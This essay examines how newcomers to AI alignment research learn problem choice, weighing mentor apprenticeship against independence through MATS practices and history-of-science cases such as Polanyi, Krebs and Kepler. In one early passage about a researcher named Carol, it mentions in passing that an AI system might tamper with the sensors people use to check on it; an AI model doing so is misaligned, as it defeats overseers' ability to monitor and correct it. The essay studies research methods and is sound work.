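Wentworth imagines two recent graduates, Alice and Bob, who both enter the field through MATS or a similar route. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she realises that she is making no progress and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge reach the right answer. He soon has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders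 keep paying him. Wentworth doubts that Bob's results address any real bottleneck, but funders can see results much more easily than they can measure their effect on humanity's survival. He grants that the easy problems could be the right ones, but argues that the field would favour them either way.

A third character, Carol, is also working on eliciting latent knowledge when she notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether one could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. According to Wentworth, most people in her position never ask whether the easier work helps, because their friends and colleagues treat it as useful.

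If Wentworth is right, apprenticeship makes the selection stronger over time. Alice leaves the field while Bob stays and becomes a mentor, so the next newcomers learn from him. They may never hear why Alice gave up, even though that was probably the most useful thing either had learned.

Funders' comments to MATS in 2024 fit part of this account. Those who supported independent researchers saw plenty of talented applicants, but they wanted more proposals on a few existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. When MATS published this, Benson-Tilsen objected that what current teams want to hire isn't the same as what alignment needs. He considered the reply that people in the field make mistakes but their combined judgement is still the best available. He answered that this depends on how much they know about turning effort into progress. Newcomers should help them if they know a lot,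 but if they know very little, they need newcomers to try something else.

Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, supported him with a thought experiment. Suppose 10,000 researchers worked on interpretability and 10 on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means to have goals and beliefs and act on them. Interpretability would then have nearly all the jobs, funding and concrete ideas for further work, and Collman expected almost everyone to call it the most promising direction. He asked whether MATS should therefore train people almost entirely for interpretability. The same would happen in reverse if agent foundations had the 10,000 researchers, so the number of openings is weak evidence of which direction is better.

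Apprenticeship tends to preserve the relative sizes of research areas. Suppose 10,000 people work in interpretability and 10 in agent foundations. If each of them trains one successor over the next five years and nobody leaves, there will be 20,000 in interpretability and 20 in agent foundations. The ratio will still be 1,000 to 1, even if agent foundations is more promising. To change it, someone would have to pay newcomers to work in areas with few mentors.

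Kidd replied for MATS that its report described the openings that existed and wasn't meant to recommend which ones should exist. He pointed out that MATS had supported several theoretical agendas, including Wentworth's. A MATS fellow could therefore be an apprentice and still work on the kind of problem that Wentworth thinks the field avoids. Kidd accepted that talented newcomers who wanted to do theory had few mentors, jobs or grants. But when Benson-Tilsen proposed paying promising people to think for three years without a plan, Kidd doubted that this would work without good mentoring and feedback.

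Wentworth's essay offers a mechanism and some invented cases. He assumed that most of the field was choosing problems because they were easy rather than important, and referred readers elsewhere for the arguments. One later reviewer thought that much of what he criticised was people sensibly prioritising problems they could make progress on. The reviewer also said he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and read most of the essay as a complaint that other people's taste differed from his. Another reviewer found the essay insightful but thought that researchers with well-developed taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem. A commenter arguing with Benson-Tilsen used mountain climbing to make a related point, that the part that looks hardest from a distance may not be the hardest once you are climbing.

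### Newcomers without mentors inherit a framing too

The best reply to these arguments is that avoiding mentors doesn't make newcomers think for themselves. They still learn what counts as a good problem from friends, online forums and whatever is popular that year. Carol's social circle, for example, reassured her without a mentor's help.

Fashion can strongly influence the framing researchers adopt. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (late 2025) describes a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some researchers in natural language processing complained that the new arrivals kept rediscovering existing methods because they paid little attention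 to mainstream academic work. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe noted that demand from students had even drawn some academics into the area, and in those cases the advisors took up the newcomers' framing.

Recruiting from outside the field doesn't avoid the problem either. Wentworth wants alignment to attract people about as able as a postdoctoral physicist, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the current one. He evidently expects even very able people to need an environment that rewards work on hard problems. A commenter who had tried to recruit mathematics olympiad medallists replied that the idea had already failed. His main example was Scott Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist who spent time at OpenAI and, in the commenter's view, mostly applied techniques from his old field. The commenter admitted that this was a single case, but it illustrates how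 experts can bring a framing from their old field.

The critics concede much of this. Conjecture listed the lack of feedback as a serious problem for people who start alone. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that nobody can become an expert on most of the questions they care about, so everyone must defer on many of them. He also warns newcomers against showing independence by asking the easiest question that challenges an assumption, such as what "alignment" even means. He thinks people often do this to avoid hearing what someone in the field is trying to teach them.

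A mentor has one clear advantage over a fashion, which is that a newcomer can ask a mentor for reasons. But peers are a weaker check on the mentor than they seem if they learned from the same people. Suppose a newcomer asks 25 researchers to rate an idea, and each typically misses its true value by 2 points. If the correlation between any two researchers' errors is ρ, the average of n ratings is typically off by

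2 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the raters' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of 25 ratings is off by 0.4 points, as before. If ρ is 0.5, it is off by about 1.4 points, which is almost no better than the 1.6 points for four ratings. *Tools for deferring gracefully* also warns that deference leads to correlated failures and makes open questions look settled.

More opinions from the same circle would therefore help a newcomer much less than a few from people who learned the field differently. Olah suggests finding a neighbouring school of research with different taste, making the strongest case for its view, and working out why one agrees or disagrees. A fellow on an SAE project could do this with agent foundations, or with the natural language processing (NLP) researchers who think interpretability researchers keep reinventing methods from NLP.

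## The case for a limited apprenticeship that ends in independence

A newcomer can also join a senior researcher's agenda with a plan to become independent. They start on a problem the mentor chose and choose more of their problems themselves as they improve, until the mentor no longer has a say. This keeps the quick correction that supporters of apprenticeship value, and it addresses critics' concerns by letting newcomers practise choosing problems while someone experienced can still object. The hard part is deciding when each step should happen and making sure it does.

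### Cognitive apprenticeship

In *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1986, later a 1989 book chapter), Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman asked how schools could teach reading, writing and mathematics the way a workshop teaches a craft. They drew on Jean Lave's study of a West African tailor's shop. Apprentices there watch the masters, then assemble garments from pieces someone else has cut, and only later learn to cut the cloth. They make drawers, which have straight lines and few pieces, before blouses with collars and pockets.

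Collins and colleagues divided this kind of teaching into several parts. In modelling, the expert does the task while the learner watches. In coaching, the expert watches the learner and offers hints, corrections and new tasks. In scaffolding, the learner gets support to finish tasks they can't yet manage alone, and in fading, the expert gradually removes that support.

Mathematical thinking isn't visible the way a tailor's work is, so the teacher has to think aloud. Alan Schoenfeld invited the college students in his problem-solving class to bring difficult problems, which he tried to solve on the spot. He sometimes floundered, and the students saw the dead ends that textbooks leave out. When they worked in groups, he asked what they were doing, why they were doing it, and how it would help them solve the problem. They gradually learned to expect these questions and to ask them of themselves.

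A later article for teachers, also called *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, describes reading lessons in which the teacher and students took turns leading the discussion. In a pilot study, poor readers' scores on comprehension tests rose from 15% to 85% after about twenty sessions. Six months later they scored 60%, and one more session brought them back to 85%. These gains are large, but they are much weaker evidence that fading (gradually withdrawing help) works for choosing research problems, because a teacher can mark a reading test in minutes, while a mentor may wait months to see how well the learner chose.

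Collins and colleagues thought teachers should eventually let students choose their own problems. They called this last step exploration and described it as "fading in problem setting". They also warned that students don't automatically know how to explore a subject productively, so a teacher can't just withdraw.

### What the handover would look like

In the SAE team example, the mentor at first assigns the newcomer's project, retraining the SAEs on chat data. To show how to choose a project as well as how to carry it out, the mentor would also describe the other projects they considered that week and why they rejected them. Otherwise the newcomer sees only the chosen project, much as a textbook reader sees only the proof that worked.

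For the next project, the mentor offers perhaps four questions. The newcomer picks one and writes down why before hearing which the mentor prefers. The mentor has still ruled out all other questions, but the newcomer now has to compare problems.

After that, the newcomer proposes questions and the mentor criticises them. *Research Taste Exercises* includes a suggestion from the researcher Preetum Nakkiran that would suit this stage. Before committing a month or more to a question, the newcomer would write a few pages on why it is interesting, why the answer would be valuable and what they expect to find, and then ask for feedback. The newcomer must be free to go ahead after hearing the objections, because a mentor with a veto is still choosing the problem. By the end of the apprenticeship, the mentor only reads the results.

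The order of the projects matters too. In traditional apprenticeship, the demands of the job determine what the learner practises, which Collins and colleagues considered one of its great inefficiencies. An SAE team may need somebody to run the same comparison on ten models, but a newcomer will learn very little from the tenth. Schoenfeld gave his students problems where the technique they had just learned was no use, so that they would learn when to apply it. Similarly, a newcomer who has just learned to train SAEs could benefit from a problem that a simple probe handles better than an SAE.

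Traditional apprentices often had several masters, which helped them see that a task could be done in more than one way and that no single person had all the expertise. Having several mentors partly addresses the worry about framing, though a second mentor from the same SAE team would add little.

MATS promised fellows increasing independence during its autumn 2026 programme, but its mentors differ in how much choice they allow. In a cybersecurity stream, fellows worked on an assigned direction but chose their own tactics, while the mentors of a biodefence stream offered a short list of projects. A fellow starts at whatever level of independence the mentor prefers, and could stay there for all ten weeks.

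### Fast skills first

In September 2025, Nanda set out a timetable based on how quickly each research skill gives feedback. Newcomers start with writing and debugging experiments, then learn to explore without getting stuck, then to decide when to abandon a direction, and finally to come up with good ideas.

He tells newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, without worrying yet about the quality of their ideas. If they lack a skill they need, such as choosing a good problem, he advises them to "cheat" by extending a published paper or getting an idea from a mentor.

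After that they work in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each, they review what happened and switch to something else unless the project is going very well. Someone who works in two-week sprints for a year decides about 26 times whether a problem deserves more time, compared with about twice for someone who finishes two long projects. This gives them practice at choosing problems, though the practice is limited because a question can be worth two weeks without being worth two years.

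Nanda also wants people to start generating ideas at this stage, at least 20 in an hour. He adds a step to Olah's rating exercise by having newcomers rate the ideas privately before seeing the mentor's ratings. This matters for independence, because a newcomer who sees the mentor's score first may never find out what they would have thought on their own. For the best few ideas, he suggests asking how surprising it would be to work on one for a month and find nothing interesting.

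On this schedule, a full-time newcomer starts practising problem choice after about two months, whereas Shah advised deferring for about three years. The newcomer can do both by making choices that a mentor checks during the years in between. Shah was describing when people should trust their own intuitions over an expert's, and they can hardly develop those intuitions without using them.

Olah's review of alternatives every one to two years would come later, once the newcomer has work they could leave. In a planned apprenticeship, the review could also be the deadline for the mentor to stop choosing for the newcomer. Nanda similarly thinks PhD students should seriously consider other opportunities at least every six months. Scheduling the review helps because a newcomer who has absorbed the mentor's framing may not have the doubts that would otherwise prompt one.

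### Download but don't defer

MATS was already trying to combine apprenticeship with independence in 2023, when it told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn their mentors' picture of the field thoroughly without treating it as settled. Kidd described other safeguards besides the research plans and changes of mentor. Fellows usually shared an office with others in their stream, so MATS tried to separate members of the same stream in housing and discussion groups. It also had support staff who did not evaluate fellows, so that fellows could get help with problems they wouldn't take to their mentor.

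In its instructions for the summer 2024 cohort, *Research Plan* (2024), MATS required fellows to justify choosing their particular project, besides describing the danger and how the project would help. MATS expected the plan to take five to eight hours. Of the 100 points available, 20 were for the account of the danger, 40 for the argument that the project would help, and 40 for the planned work.

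Writing such a plan would make it hard for a fellow to go all summer without asking why the project matters. That would help counter the deference on background questions that worries Benson-Tilsen. However, a fellow could score well by clearly explaining the mentor's reasons. The marking scheme didn't require fellows to say which other projects they had considered or where they disagreed with the mentor.

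In *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026), whose title abbreviates two names for the plan, MATS later compared the scores with mentors' evaluations in three cohorts of 72 to 98 fellows. The rank correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The scores' correlations with whether fellows later published were between −0.03 and 0.08.

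A low correlation with mentors' opinions might be welcome if the plans measured a fellow's own judgement about problems. MATS suggested that the graders and mentors might have been assessing different things, but also that the scores might have been mostly noise. Publications can't settle which is true, because many published papers address badly chosen questions. MATS decided to keep the plans because they force fellows to think, and to use mentors' evaluations to judge how well fellows had done.

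### A year of decisions

A mentor who wants to reduce support needs to know how much the newcomer can manage alone. A crooked seam in the tailor's shop is visible at once, but poor judgment in research may not be, so the newcomer could keep a log. Nanda recommends writing down why an experiment seems right and checking later whether it was. For each decision, a fuller log would include the newcomer's own choice and reasons, their prediction of the mentor's choice, the mentor's actual choice, and any result.

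Suppose a newcomer keeps this log for a year and correctly predicts 20 of the mentor's first 40 decisions and 34 of the last 40. The rise from 50% to 85% shows that they have learned how the mentor thinks, mistakes included, but not that they can think independently.

The decisions on which they disagreed are more informative. Suppose that 12 of these produced a result and that the newcomer was right in 7. If each disagreement were a coin toss, the chance of being right in 7 or more would be

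(792 + 495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4096 ≈ 0.39.

The numbers in brackets count the ways of being right in exactly 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 cases, out of 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences. A result that luck would produce 39% of the time is very weak evidence of better judgement. That figure would have fallen to 2% if the newcomer had been right in 10 of the 12 cases.

Waiting for more data takes a long time. If the newcomer really is right in 7 out of every 12 disagreements, it would take roughly 220 disagreements to have an 80% chance of passing the usual 5% test for luck. At 12 a year, that is about 18 years. Someone who is right three times out of four would need about 23 disagreements, or two years.

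But newcomers don't have to be better than their mentors to be ready to choose. A newcomer who is right in half of their disagreements over which of two options is better is doing as well as the mentor on those decisions. If the newcomer were right in only a quarter of them, they would get 7 or more out of 12 only about 1.4% of the time. So the log is decent evidence that the newcomer isn't far behind the mentor, although it can't show that they are ahead.

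Even this depends on what the 12 decisions were about. Most decisions that can be checked within a year concern experiments, so the newcomer might have been right 7 times about baselines and datasets without ever testing a choice of problem. The pair will also usually try the mentor's option, so the log will contain more results for the mentor's choices. If the mentor's option fails, the newcomer's might have failed as well. A short trial of both would help when it takes little time and compute.

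Olah suggests getting results another way, by watching what happens when other people try an idea the newcomer has already had. A researcher who brainstorms regularly has tens or hundreds of ideas for every one they try, and some of those ideas will turn up in other people's papers. If the newcomer wrote down a prediction beforehand, each such paper tests their taste in problems with almost no extra work.

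### Why a mentor might not let go

Critics can object that nothing makes the mentor hand over the choice of problems. By the time newcomers are ready to choose their own, they have also become very good at extending the mentor's agenda. A mentor who let them choose would lose that skilled help and have more proposals to criticise.

*Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) models this incentive using an expert who trains a novice with no money to pay for it. Faster training makes the novice more productive, but it leaves the expert with less to teach and therefore less hold over them. The expert profits most by first teaching just enough for the novice to produce 1/e (about 37%) of what a fully trained worker would. After that, the novice earns the remaining knowledge through work. The novice eventually learns everything, but the training takes longer than it should.

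A time limit alone may not fix this. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, extended the model so that the apprentice could also work inefficiently hard in exchange for training. They found that limiting the length of an apprenticeship can increase overwork unless effort is also limited.

Alignment fellowships differ from these models in some helpful ways. MATS funds the fellows and sets the end date, and a mentor who cares about the field gains something when a former fellow starts a promising agenda. But the mentor still has a lot of influence over whether a fellow continues in the programme. According to *Applying to MATS*, the extension makes up about 60% of fellows' total time in the programme, and MATS admits fellows to it based on their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of their work. An older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*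 said MATS usually deferred to the mentor's judgement. Fellows who think their mentor's agenda is mistaken therefore have to say so to the person whose endorsement they need.

The next job may not complete the handover either. Nanda, who has no PhD and is generally sceptical of them, accepts that a PhD is a great place to learn to set one's own agenda. He thinks this is harder to learn in industry, where agendas often come from the top, though teams vary. So a fellow who goes straight to a company could spend years on assigned problems after the apprenticeship ends.

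Universities have at least stated a norm of increasing independence. *The aspect of increasing independence in early academic career phases*, German guidance from Wissenschaftliche Integrität, calls for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers to be given increasing freedom at a pace that suits their career stage. But a mentor who agrees with this can still sincerely believe, every year, that the newcomer needs another year.

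MATS (2026) announced a separate residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers who are ready to work independently, with the first intake due in early 2027. Its Incubation track is for founding new agendas and excludes people who want to extend an existing one. MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard* describes advisers who mainly give their views at milestones and do not supervise residents day to day. This is close to the last stage of fading. But the residency will take at most 30 people a year, compared with 120 fellows in the summer 2026 cohort alone, and MATS expects them to arrive with a substantial body of work.

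Ordinary mentors could borrow an idea from MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*. Applicants to the Incubation track must submit a 90-day plan that specifies when they would stop or change direction. In their first week, a mentor and newcomer could write down similar conditions for the handover and give a copy to a research manager who doesn't depend on either of them.

The conditions for independence shouldn't include agreement with the mentor. If newcomers can choose their own projects as soon as their proposals look good to the mentor, those who have most fully absorbed the mentor's taste will tend to become independent first, and a newcomer with a strange but excellent idea might wait longest. Critics could reasonably object that this isn't real independence.

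### What an early handover costs

Supporters of a longer apprenticeship worry instead that a fixed end date would waste the mentor's knowledge. If the mentor can still spot in ten minutes that a project will fail, it seems perverse for them to keep quiet because the schedule has reached its final stage. Novices also tend to become confident too early, as Nanda observed, so the newcomers who most want control may not be the most ready for it.

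Independence may also develop too unevenly for an apprenticeship to end on a single date. Asia Research News' *Why researcher independence doesn’t start or end with a PhD* (2026) describes a study in which six education researchers at different career stages examined their own experience and concluded that independence keeps developing well after the doctorate and depends on academic relationships and institutions. Six people's reflections on their own careers in another field can't establish when alignment mentors should step back, but a newcomer might well be ready to choose a two-week project long before a two-year one.

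As a rough calculation, suppose a newcomer does four projects a year, and that 40% of the projects a mentor chooses turn out well, compared with 20% of those the newcomer chooses. If the newcomer chooses two of the four, they can expect 0.4 fewer good projects that year than if the mentor chose them all. They will do 40 more projects over the next ten years, so the early practice makes up for that loss if it raises their success rate over that time by just one percentage point.

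Counting only the next two years leaves eight more projects, so the practice has to raise the success rate by five percentage points. A mentor who expects AI to transform the field within a couple of years therefore has more reason to keep choosing the problems than one training someone for a long career.

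## What scientists say about learning taste from a master

The question of when a mentor should step back only matters if newcomers need a mentor. If they could learn taste from books or by working alone, they could avoid the mentor's framing altogether. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the best-known argument that they can't learn it that way. Many successful scientists also say they learned what mattered most from one particular teacher, though there are good reasons not to accept all of this.

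### Rules that nobody can state

Polanyi set out his argument in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He began with skills whose rules the skilled person doesn't know. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn keeps the bicycle up. For a lean of angle θ at speed v, the turn needs a curvature of

1/r = g tan θ / v²,

where r is the radius of the turn and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean requires a turn only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and memorising the formula wouldn't help anyone ride. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, because skilled people use it but can't fully put it into words.

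Polanyi thought that scientific discovery relies on tacit knowledge. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he argued that scientists recognise real patterns in nature much as people recognise shapes, though these patterns are too difficult for ordinary perception. If he was right, scientists use tacit knowledge to judge what is worth investigating as well as to handle apparatus.

Nobody can write complete instructions for an art if its practitioners don't know all the rules. Polanyi concluded that such an art can be passed on only by example, from master to apprentice. The apprentice unconsciously picks up the rules by watching and imitating, including some that the master doesn't know. Because nobody can state these rules, the apprentice can't check them first and has to trust the master. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reprints a passage that describes the apprentice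 as someone who "surrenders himself to that extent uncritically to the imitation of another". Polanyi saw what happens without such contact in Hungary, where an imported machine for blowing light bulbs failed for a year to make one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

Polanyi's own example of riding a bicycle counts against the claim that a tacit skill can be learned only from a master. Most people learn to ride by wobbling and falling off, and watching an expert helps them very little. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* makes a weaker claim, that apprenticeship is far more effective than inadequate words combined with trial and error. How much more effective it is must depend on the skill. A cyclist finds out within a second or two that a turn was too shallow, whereas a researcher may need a year to find out that a problem was badly chosen.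 So the argument that taste is tacit mainly rules out learning it from written advice. The case that newcomers need a mentor also depends on research feedback being slow.

Polanyi's argument also gives critics of apprenticeship some support. Apprentices who absorb rules unconsciously will absorb bad ones along with the good. Nanda's advice to paraphrase the mentor's reasoning works only for reasons the mentor can state. If a mentor always prefers problems that produce a graph within a month but has never noticed this, the apprentice may learn the same preference without either of them discussing it. Polanyi expected scientists eventually to judge for themselves, and infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes him on the personal judgement a discoverer exercises in relating evidence to reality. But someone who began by imitating uncritically needs a way to find out which habits to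 drop.

### Copying a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how tacit knowledge passes between laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure and that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Collins interviewed the British teams, and later the five North American laboratories the technique had come from, about who had learned what from whom.

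Much had been written about the laser by then, but nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a team with a working laser, or had sent or received staff. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

Part of the trouble was that the experts didn't know which details mattered. One Canadian researcher realised only from past experience that another team's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then considered insignificant. A laser builder told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked.

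This supports Polanyi's view of written instructions, but personal contact passed on mistakes as well. One source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' shape and gave the impression that it had to be very precise. A British team found the electrodes impossible to machine, and Collins thought it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Electrodes that another British team had filed roughly to shape worked perfectly well, as did the lengths of aluminium banister rail that an American team had used.

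The study's relevance to choosing problems is less clear. Every team had already decided to build a TEA laser and could tell it had succeeded when the laser fired. A newcomer who has chosen a research problem gets no such signal. Collins believed that theoretical science also depends on tacit knowledge, but admitted he didn't know how to study the development of theoretical concepts directly. Collins (2001) lists other areas where researchers had found tacit knowledge, including nuclear weapons, biological procedures and veterinary surgery, but these cases are also mostly about getting something to work.

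Collins's case in 2001 was a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Russian scientists had made the measurement, and Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat it. He suggested that experimental reports could help by including a little more information. Some knowledge is therefore tacit only because nobody has thought to write it down. The same may be true of a mentor's taste. A mentor who never explained why they turned down three projects last month might be able to do so quite well if asked.

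The laser study includes one striking choice of problem, and it doesn't fit the picture of a master passing on taste. The Canadians who built the first TEA laser had presumably learned laser physics from somebody, but they tried this design despite written and verbal assurances from experts that the principle couldn't possibly work. They got it working by trial and error. A journal then rejected their first article because the referee didn't find it particularly interesting.

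Collins later came to think that much tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Taber (2013), reviewing one of his books, reports the idea that individuals draw on knowledge located in society. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins compared doing science to learning a language or a culture. Children learn a language from everybody around them, and a child who heard only one speaker would copy that speaker's oddities. If taste is like this, newcomers need to spend time among people who have it, and would be better off with several masters than with one.

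### What laureates remember

Harriet Zuckerman, another sociologist, asked Nobel laureates about their careers, and their answers bear much more directly on problem choice. *Scientific Elite* (1977) covers the 92 laureates who did their prize-winning research in the United States and won by 1972. Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the country. Forty-eight of the 92, or about 52%, had been students, postdocs or junior collaborators of older laureates.

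The laureates told her that they valued seeing how a first-rate scientist thought and worked, and learning how good a piece of research had to be. They said facts were the least important thing they had learned. Other people in the laboratory often knew more than the master.

The sociologist Robert Merton drew on the same interviews in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). He reported that the interviewees cared about finding problems as well as solving them, and thought that a growing sense of which problems were fundamental mattered most. That is a good description of research taste, and they typically said they had acquired it while training in stimulating laboratories. One recalled that working for a future laureate had led him to look for important things instead of endless detail.

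Still, Olah's warning about survivorship bias applies to grateful apprentices too, because Zuckerman talked only to winners. Her study left out any apprentices who learned the same high standards but discovered little, or who adopted a master's mistaken idea and spent their careers on it.

The figure of 52% is also hard to interpret, because masters choose gifted apprentices. Suppose there are 1,000 young scientists, 20 of them exceptional, and laureates take on 50 of the 1,000, including 10 of the exceptional ones. Suppose also that only exceptional scientists win prizes, and that each has a one in ten chance wherever they train. We would expect one winner among the laureates' 50 apprentices and one among the other 950. Half the winners would have trained under a laureate, and laureates' apprentices would be 19 times as likely to win as the others, even though the masters had taught them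 nothing.

Apprentices also choose their masters. Zuckerman found that future Nobel laureates had often sought theirs out, in many cases before the master had won the prize. Someone who can pick out a future laureate from dozens of professors already has some research taste.

Famous teachers can also help without teaching. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) recalls that the laureates repeatedly told Zuckerman that eminent scientists get more credit than they deserve. Apprentices in a well-known laboratory may get more attention and better equipment and jobs, which makes it easier to work on an important problem.

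In *The Nobel Family*, the economist Richard Tol (2024) traced the teachers of 727 Nobel laureates and placed 696 of the laureates in a single academic family tree. This count needs a comparison group, because most scientists who never won a Nobel may well belong to the same tree. Academic family trees merge as one follows them back, since there were few professors a few centuries ago.

In LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024), Tol compared economists who won the Nobel with others who could have won, and found that having a laureate among one's students helped most. Among people who deserved to win, having studied under a laureate lowered the odds of winning, though Tol presumed that it made them more likely to be considered. This may be partly because past laureates can nominate candidates. Winning an economics prize is very different from having research taste, but the result does suggest that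 a famous teacher gets people noticed.

Counts of this kind can also list the same successful pupil under several masters. The biochemist Christian de Duve told Web of Stories that Hugo Theorell's pupils included three Nobel laureates and the Coris' scientific offspring included six, and he counted himself in both groups. He had worked with Theorell and the Coris, so he belongs on both lists, but they don't show which of these mentors taught him to choose problems.

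### Krebs's memory and Krebs's notebooks

Students often asked Hans Krebs, who discovered the cycle of reactions through which cells get most of their energy from food, how to win a Nobel Prize. He answered in 1967 with *The Making of a Scientist*. He was certain that he owed his own prize to the years he spent in Otto Warburg's Berlin laboratory, from age 25 to 29. Warburg had said much the same about his teacher, Emil Fischer, who had been a pupil of Adolf von Baeyer. All four men won the prize. Krebs traced this line of teachers and pupils back to the French chemist Claude Berthollet, born in 1748, and firmly denied that nepotism played any part in its success.

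Krebs thought that people could learn technical skills from many teachers, but that a distinguished teacher passed on attitudes. He had learned from Warburg to ask the right kind of question, invent tools for answering it, check his facts and criticise himself ruthlessly. He believed that scientists learn from the great figures of science, not from books, how to choose problems that are worthwhile and soluble.

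The historian Frederic Holmes compared this account with Krebs's laboratory notebooks. In *Der historische Ursprung des Krebs-Cyclus* (1998), he concluded that Krebs took little more from Warburg into his independent work than some superb experimental methods and a conviction that they would be useful for studying metabolism. With these methods Krebs could quickly measure how slices of living tissue consumed oxygen, so he could test one suggestion after another, most of them from recent journals.

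Krebs also remembered a smoother path than the one he had taken. He described his discovery as a slow evolution over five years, but Holmes found several separate attempts with different aims. Krebs began looking for the intermediate steps in February 1933, got stuck by December and went back to other problems for about two years. He looked intensively for a cycle only in the last few weeks before the discovery in 1937, after reading a paper by Carl Martius and Franz Knoop.

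Krebs's tribute to his teacher, Warburg, could still be accurate despite these findings. Holmes admired the confidence with which Krebs tackled the central problems of his field, and Warburg said he had learned from Fischer to attack the great unsolved problems and force a solution through countless experiments. Krebs could have learned that attitude from Warburg without it showing in his notebooks. But few of Krebs's leading ideas came from Warburg, so if Warburg did teach him problem choice, Krebs learned how to pick well from questions that other people had published.

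Krebs may have remembered Warburg too kindly as well. Otto's *Warburg effect(s)* (2016), which draws partly on Krebs's own biography of Warburg, reports that contemporaries found Warburg charming and generous, but also vindictive towards opponents and unwilling to accept criticism of his ideas. He kept arguing that damaged respiration causes cancer long after another researcher presented contrary evidence in 1939. He could have been ruthless about his measurements and stubborn about his theories, and an apprentice might then have learned either habit, or both.

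Krebs said that students learn as much from their peers as from their teachers, and that this had been true of him. Warburg's laboratory shared a building with Otto Meyerhof's, where two future laureates were working, and at the weekly colloquia Krebs met Lise Meitner, Fritz Haber and Polanyi. Because Krebs and Polanyi had both worked in the same part of Berlin, at a time when it held an extraordinary number of good scientists, their agreement about apprenticeship is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

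Krebs's account of molecular biology also supports the critics. He saw it as one of the two great advances in the science of his century, and noticed that it came largely from outside traditional biology departments. Chemists, physicists and biologists developed it together, often in physics laboratories or independent institutes. Many of them had apprenticed in a different field, so they didn't share the traditional biologists' view of which questions were worth asking.

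### Apprentices who disobeyed

The journalist Robert Kanigel followed one line of American biomedical researchers in *Apprentice to Genius* (1986). Bernard Brodie taught Julius Axelrod, who taught Solomon Snyder, who taught Candace Pert. They passed down, among other things, a liking for bold ideas that a quick, rough experiment could test. Brodie's phrase for this was "take a flier."

Two of the students in this line clashed with their mentors. Axelrod started as Brodie's technician, without a doctorate. They fell out over credit for a discovery, and Axelrod left and took a PhD in his forties. After the break, he did the work on chemical messengers in the nervous system that won him a Nobel Prize in 1970. Pert was Snyder's graduate student when she looked for the opiate receptor, the part of a nerve cell that drugs like morphine attach to. By her own account, Snyder told her to drop the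 search after months of failure, and she ran the successful experiment anyway. They published the discovery together in 1973.

If Pert's account is right, she was a better judge than her mentor of when to give up, which is a matter of taste. The family habit of quick experiments probably helped her, because it let her find out who was right within days, without anyone's permission. A newcomer who doubts an AI alignment agenda usually has no experiment that would settle the question so quickly.

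### Tradition and anomalies

Thomas Kuhn thought that science needs people whose training has narrowed them. In *The Essential Tension*, a 1959 lecture, he criticised the idea that a good scientist is above all open-minded. Science students spend years on textbook problems with known solutions, and rarely meet rival ways of seeing their subject. Kuhn accepted that this is a poor way to encourage fresh ideas, but it gives people exact expectations. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) argues that such expectations help scientists make discoveries, because someone who knows precisely what should happen can spot a problem that a person with vague expectations would take for noise.

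Johannes Kepler is a well-documented example, and his main work also required him to reject his mentor's view. In 1600 he became an assistant to the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who held that the Sun goes round the Earth while the other planets go round the Sun. Tycho wanted Kepler to use his observations to support this system. Kepler already agreed with Copernicus that the Earth goes round the Sun, and Tycho never changed his mind.

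Kepler accepted Tycho's standards of measurement. His best model of Mars with a circular orbit differed from the observations by up to 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Earlier astronomers would have ignored such an error because their measurements were no more accurate. Kepler knew that Tycho's were accurate to about 2 arcminutes, so he rejected the model. He ended up with an elliptical orbit around the Sun, which he published in *Astronomia Nova* (1609).

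An apprentice can keep a master's standards and reject the master's framing, as Kepler did with Tycho Brahe. But Kepler had some advantages. An earlier teacher, Michael Maestlin, had taught him about Copernicus, so he already had a rival framing. Tycho also died in 1601, less than two years after Kepler joined him. Someone who first learns a field through one mentor, and needs that mentor's endorsement, is in a weaker position to reject the mentor's framing.

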